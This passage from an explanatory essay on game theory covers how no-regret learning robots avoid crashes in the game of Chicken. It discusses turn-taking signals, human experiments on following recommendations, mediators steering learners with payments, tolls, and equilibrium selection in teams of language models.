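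Robots can also take turns without a light that tells them what to do. Cigler and Faltings show how in *Decentralized Anti-coordination Through Multi-agent Learning* (Cigler and Faltings, 2014), a study of radio transmitters that share channels. The transmitters all observe a random number that has nothing to do with the game, such as the last digits of a share price, and learn what to do for each of its values. With two robots and one gap, the rule is:

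1. For every value of the signal, start by going straight.
2. After a crash, switch to yielding for that value with probability p.
3. After yielding, check whether the gap stayed free. If it did, go straight the next time that value comes up.

Once exactly one robot goes straight for a given value of the signal, neither changes its action for that value again. With p = 1/2, a crash leads to this result half the time. Otherwise the robots crash again, because both persist or both back off and then both go straight again. They therefore crash twice on average for each value. Since chance decides who wins each value, more values make the outcome fairer but cause more crashes. The table measures fairness by the Jain index, which is 1 when both robots win equally often.

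| Signal values | Expected crashes | Jain index | Chance that one robot wins every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.67 | 50% |
| 5 | 10 | 0.83 | 6% |
| 20 | 40 | 0.95 | 0.0002% |

If each robot instead tossed a coin for its first move on each value, the number of crashes would halve.

Exponential weights can also use such a signal, by keeping separate totals for each of its values. But if the robots see each other's exact probabilities and one starts bolder on every value, the bolder robot wins on every value, so the signal doesn't change the outcome.

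The turn-taking rule works only if both firms adopt it, and it isn't guaranteed to be no-regret. Against a robot that goes straight at random half the time, a robot following the rule goes straight on two mornings in three and so crashes on one in three. Cigler and Faltings assume that the agents are willing to cooperate. They note that a selfish agent could keep using the channel until the others gave up, and that charging for access would prevent this.

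### Do people follow recommendations in Chicken?

*Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2010) studied people playing Chicken against changing opponents. Each player earned 7 if both yielded and 0 if both went straight. If only one yielded, that player earned 3 and the other earned 9. In half the rounds, each player privately received a recommendation to yield or go straight, drawn from a distribution the players had been told about. The experiment compared four distributions.

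| Recommendations | Both go straight | One goes, one yields | Both yield | Average payoff if followed | Correlated equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0 | 100% | 0 | 6 | Yes |
| Good | 0 | 67% | 33% | 6.33 | Yes |
| Bad | 20% | 80% | 0 | 4.8 | Yes |
| Very good | 0 | 20% | 80% | 6.8 | No |

Without recommendations, people played roughly the mixed equilibrium, in which each earns 5.4 and 16% of rounds end in a crash. They followed the fair-coin and good recommendations more often than the other two, but not always. The bad recommendations resemble the faulty light that reaches the cap on crashes, which is 25% in this game. People's reluctance to follow them suggests that a recommendation alone is not enough to get players into a crash-heavy equilibrium, even when obeying is each player's best reply.

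In an earlier experiment with a similar game, Cason and Sharma's *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria* found that people resisted some recommendations but followed them when playing against robots that always obeyed. They had apparently doubted the other players more than the recommendations. People followed about 80% of recommendations in the main version, according to Duffy and Feltovich.

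That would not be enough at the gap. If each robot independently obeyed the fair light 80% of the time, they would crash on 16% of mornings, because they crash when the robot with green obeys and the one with red doesn't. A robot that sees green should go straight only if the other obeys a red light at least 90% of the time. In general, the threshold is 1 − 1/L, so with L = 1,000 the other robot must obey a red light at least 99.9% of the time.

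Unequal outcomes can also reduce obedience. In *Payoff inequity reduces the effectiveness of correlated–equilibrium recommendations*, Anbarcı, Feltovich and Gürdal (2018) studied games in which two players must choose differently to earn anything, and one choice pays more. People nearly always followed a recommendation that favoured them. They followed an unfavourable one less often when the gap between the two payoffs was larger or when they had less to lose by disobeying. In Chicken with L = 10, running a red light leaves a player 9 points worse off, so resentment of the favoured player should matter less. *An Experimental Study on Learning Correlated Equilibrium in Routing Games* (2022) also reports high long-run obedience among people given private advice on which route to take.

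The robots must also agree on what the colours mean. Going on red and stopping on green would work just as well if everybody did it. But if one robot follows each convention, they crash on half the mornings and both yield on the other half, for an average of −5 each. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) uses Chicken to study how such norms spread when agents meet at random and copy the norms that earn the most. If these two conventions are the only options, the more common one earns more and takes over. A new firm therefore earns more by following the existing convention.

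### Steering by a mediator

Instead of relying on robots to obey a signal, an outside party such as a city or an insurer could pay them to. Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, show how a mediator can lead any no-regret agents to a chosen equilibrium with payments whose average goes to zero. For a pure equilibrium, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, each player's payment in a round is

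- α if everyone plays their part in the equilibrium, where α is a small bonus;
- α + 1 if the player plays its part but somebody else doesn't;
- nothing if the player itself doesn't play its part.

In Chicken, smaller compensation is enough. With L = 10, the mediator can use these payments, in points:

| Robot's part | Paid if the other robot plays its part too | Paid if the other robot doesn't |
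|---|---|---|
| Go straight | α | α + 9 |
| Yield | α | α + 1 |

Playing its part now earns a robot at least α more than the alternative, whatever the other robot does. Each time it departs, its regret grows by at least α, so the share of rounds in which it departs is at most its average regret divided by α. The mediator pays the bonus in nearly every round but pays the compensation only when a robot departs. To balance the two costs, it sets α in proportion to the square root of the average regret. If the agents' average regret falls like 1/√n over n rounds, the average payment and the distance from the target both fall like 1/n^(1/4), so halving the average payment takes 16 times as many rounds. The total payment grows like n^(3/4).

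These general bounds are loose. For Chicken with exponential weights, the bound on payments after a million mornings is still about 2.5 points per robot per morning, which is more than the difference between winning and yielding. A direct calculation with the table's payments gives a more encouraging result. Suppose both robots start with a 50% chance of going straight, η = 0.1 and α = 0.1. On average, they crash 0.9 times in total with the payments, compared with about 11 times in the first thousand mornings without them. The mediator pays about 15 points in compensation, plus the bonuses.

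No fixed total budget is enough to steer every pair of no-regret agents. Zhang, Farina and colleagues construct agents that stay in the worse of two equilibria. Whenever the mediator offers enough to make leaving worthwhile, these agents choose moves that require it to pay at least half a point, until its budget runs out. Robots running exponential weights are easier to steer. After a dozen mornings, the robot chosen to win goes straight 74% of the time and the other less than 1%, so the mediator can stop paying and the robots will continue towards the same equilibrium.

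The mediator must know the game's payoffs and a bound on the agents' regret, and it must observe their moves. To steer them to a mixed or correlated equilibrium, such as the fair traffic light, it must also send recommendations. In games with several moves, the mediator may see only the moves the players made, not what they would have done in situations that never arose. In that case, no fixed limit on the payment per round works in every game. If the limit can rise over time, the average payment over n rounds falls like 1/n^(1/8), so halving it takes 256 times as many rounds.

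The firms only have to deploy no-regret agents that learn separately for each recommendation. If the mediator combines the fair light with the payments in the table, a firm would not gain by deploying a committed robot instead. On green, the learning robot keeps going straight because the mediator compensates it for crashing. The committed robot therefore crashes on half the mornings and averages about −4.5, instead of winning every day. But this deterrent is dangerous because, if a firm commits anyway, the robots keep crashing and the mediator keeps paying until somebody withdraws a robot.

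### Steering without knowing the payoffs

A city probably doesn't know how much a delay or a dent costs a delivery firm. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the mediator learns the agents' payoffs from their behaviour. With one agent, it starts by paying the same for every action, then repeatedly lowers the payment for the actions the agent chooses and raises it for the others. Eventually the payments cancel the differences in the agent's own payoffs, so the mediator can work out those differences from the average payments. With several agents, the mediator studies one while paying the others enough to keep their actions fixed. The number of rounds it needs to learn the payoffs to within ε is proportional to 1/ε² times a polynomial in the number of joint actions.

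In Chicken, this method would cause crashes. To measure how much a robot prefers yielding when the other goes straight, the mediator makes the other robot go straight and pays the first until it is indifferent. By then the first robot goes straight about half the time. The mediator needs this measurement in two of its four experiments, one for each robot, so roughly a quarter of the learning rounds end in a crash. If crashes are serious, a mediator should estimate L some other way.

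Once the mediator knows the payoffs, it steers the agents to the equilibrium that is best for it after subtracting payments. Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove that even a mediator that knows the game from the start can't guarantee a better long-run result against every kind of no-regret agent.

Yorulmaz and Başar's *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* extended this to games with several moves in November 2026. Their mediator observes only the outcome of each round and learns the payoffs while it steers. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the distance from the best equilibrium falls as 1/n^(1/4) and the average payment falls as 1/n^(1/8).

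A firm that wants to exploit a no-regret agent faces a similar problem, because it may not know the other side's payoffs. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) studies whether a player who stops using a no-regret rule can still steer a learner to the player's own Stackelberg outcome without knowing the learner's payoffs. This is hard in general, but in Chicken the firm doesn't need to know the exact value of L, because going straight every morning works for any L above 1.

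### Payments between the agents

The firms could also let their robots pay each other. *Paying to Do Better* (Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos, 2024) studies a game in which each principal first sets a payment policy and no-regret agents then play. In its version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents without payments defect and earn 1/3 each. If one principal promises slightly more than 1/3 whenever the other agent cooperates, the other agent learns to cooperate. The paying side keeps defecting and earns nearly 5/3, while the other side earns slightly more than before. Kolumbus and colleagues prove that in two-player games, when neither principal can gain by changing its policy, both sides do at least as well as they would without payments.

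Payments between agents can harm third parties, though. In second-price auctions, where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, bidding agents can pay each other to keep bids low, and the seller's revenue can fall to almost nothing.

A firm can also use a one-sided promise to win at Chicken. Suppose the first firm promises to pay the second 1.1 points whenever both robots yield. Yielding is now better for the second robot whatever the first does, so it learns to yield. The first robot learns to go straight and wins every morning, so its firm never has to pay. The second firm can reverse this by promising over 1 point more than the first. If both promise the same amount, the promises cancel out and the robots play ordinary Chicken again.

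It would help more if the winner paid a toll to the robot that yields. With a toll of 0.9, winning alone is worth 0.1, yielding alone is worth −0.1 and the other payoffs stay the same. The cap on the crash rate between no-regret agents falls from 5.3% to 0.5%, and the crash rate in the mixed equilibrium falls from 1% to 0.01%. The number of crashes in the first few mornings would hardly change, since the robots would still have to learn to yield.

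The toll also makes defecting less attractive. Against a learner, a committed robot now earns only 0.1 more than a second learner would, but it still loses 10 if both firms commit. In the mixed equilibrium of the deployment game, both firms commit 0.01% of the time instead of 1%. A winning firm wouldn't pay voluntarily, so a road authority would probably have to collect the toll. The toll has to stay below 1, because at 1 winning is worth no more than yielding and neither robot has a reason to go through.

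### The choice of learning rule

Switching from external to swap regret can rule out further crashes only when robots have more than two options. In the game whose options include barging and edging forward, only one robot needs to adopt swap regret, the stricter rule, because a crash requires both to barge. Its owner loses nothing, since edging forward is always better than barging.

Car radars, a practical case with many options, interfere with each other when they transmit on the same frequency at the same time. *Decentralized No-Regret Frequency-Time Scheduling for FMCW Radar Interference Avoidance* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) lets each radar choose frequencies and start times with a learning rule that controls external or swap regret. In simulations, their signals collided less often than with random choices or a centrally computed Nash equilibrium, and the radars didn't need to communicate.

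The easiest way to make crashes between copies of one agent rarer is to give the copies different starting points. If the designer uses serial numbers to start one copy with a 99% chance of going straight and the other with a 1% chance, the expected total is only 0.02 crashes with η = 0.1. The copies also need independent random seeds. A firm that owns both copies has no reason to undo either measure.

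It may seem prudent to give robots smaller learning steps when crashes are worse, but in Chicken smaller steps lead to more crashes. Let y be the probability that the robot which ends up yielding goes straight. For large L and small steps, each expected crash reduces −ln(1 − y) by about ηL. This quantity falls from its starting value to nearly zero, so the total number of expected crashes is about

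−ln(1 − b) / (ηL),

where b is the starting probability of the more cautious robot. With L = 1,000 and starts of 50% and 40%, a step of 0.001 leads to about 0.6 crashes, while the step tuned for 10,000 rounds, about 0.0000083, leads to about 60. If the more cautious robot starts at 1% instead, even the tuned step leads to only about one crash. When stakes are high, designers should therefore worry less about small steps than about how boldly the robots start.

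The formula depends only on the more cautious robot's start, so one firm can prevent most of these crashes by itself. But its robot will then yield to the other, so each firm is tempted to choose a bolder start or a smaller step than its rival. The firms would need a common standard for both settings and a way to check each other's compliance.

### Selecting one equilibrium for language models

Teams of language models also have to choose among equilibria. One model may split a task into parts while another expects to debate the whole answer. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *DICE* that such teams are unstable because nothing determines how they should work together. They reward each model for keeping some randomness in its choices, with a temperature that can vary by model and situation. If this reward is strong enough compared with the models' influence on each other, only one equilibrium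 remains and learning converges to it. On six reasoning and planning benchmarks, accuracy averaged 4.3 percentage points higher than with comparable methods when the system only adjusted prompts, and 8.5 points higher when it fine-tuned the models.

A unique equilibrium isn't necessarily safe. If the two robots in Chicken share a temperature just high enough to leave only one equilibrium, they crash on about 8% of mornings, more than the cap for no-regret agents. Very different temperatures can avoid the problem, because the robot with the lower temperature then learns to yield.

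The method suits teams with a single owner, who can set all the temperatures and has no reason to defect. Rival firms would each want temperatures that favor their own agents, so they would still be in conflict over who yields.

### The difficulty of finding the best equilibrium

In a small game like Chicken, a mediator can find the best equilibrium with a short linear program over four joint outcomes. But the number of joint outcomes grows exponentially with the number of players, so forty robots that can each go straight or yield have about a trillion joint outcomes.

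Many large games have a compact description, for example because each robot's payoff depends only on how many others go straight. Fast methods can find some coarse correlated equilibrium in many such games, but finding a good one can be harder. Siddharth Barman and Katrina Ligett proved in 2015 that, for compactly described games in general, finding any coarse correlated equilibrium with a higher total payoff than the worst one is NP-hard. So unless P equals NP, no fast algorithm or learning rule can guarantee an equilibrium even slightly better than the worst one in all such games.

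Zhang, Farina and colleagues can compute the best equilibrium in polynomial time only because they measure time against the size of the full game tree, which may be enormous. The hardness result is also about the worst case, and games with a simple structure can be much easier. For example, when any number of transmitters share one channel, Cigler and Faltings's rule finds a collision-free equilibrium, and the expected number of rounds for each value of the signal grows only logarithmically with the number of transmitters.
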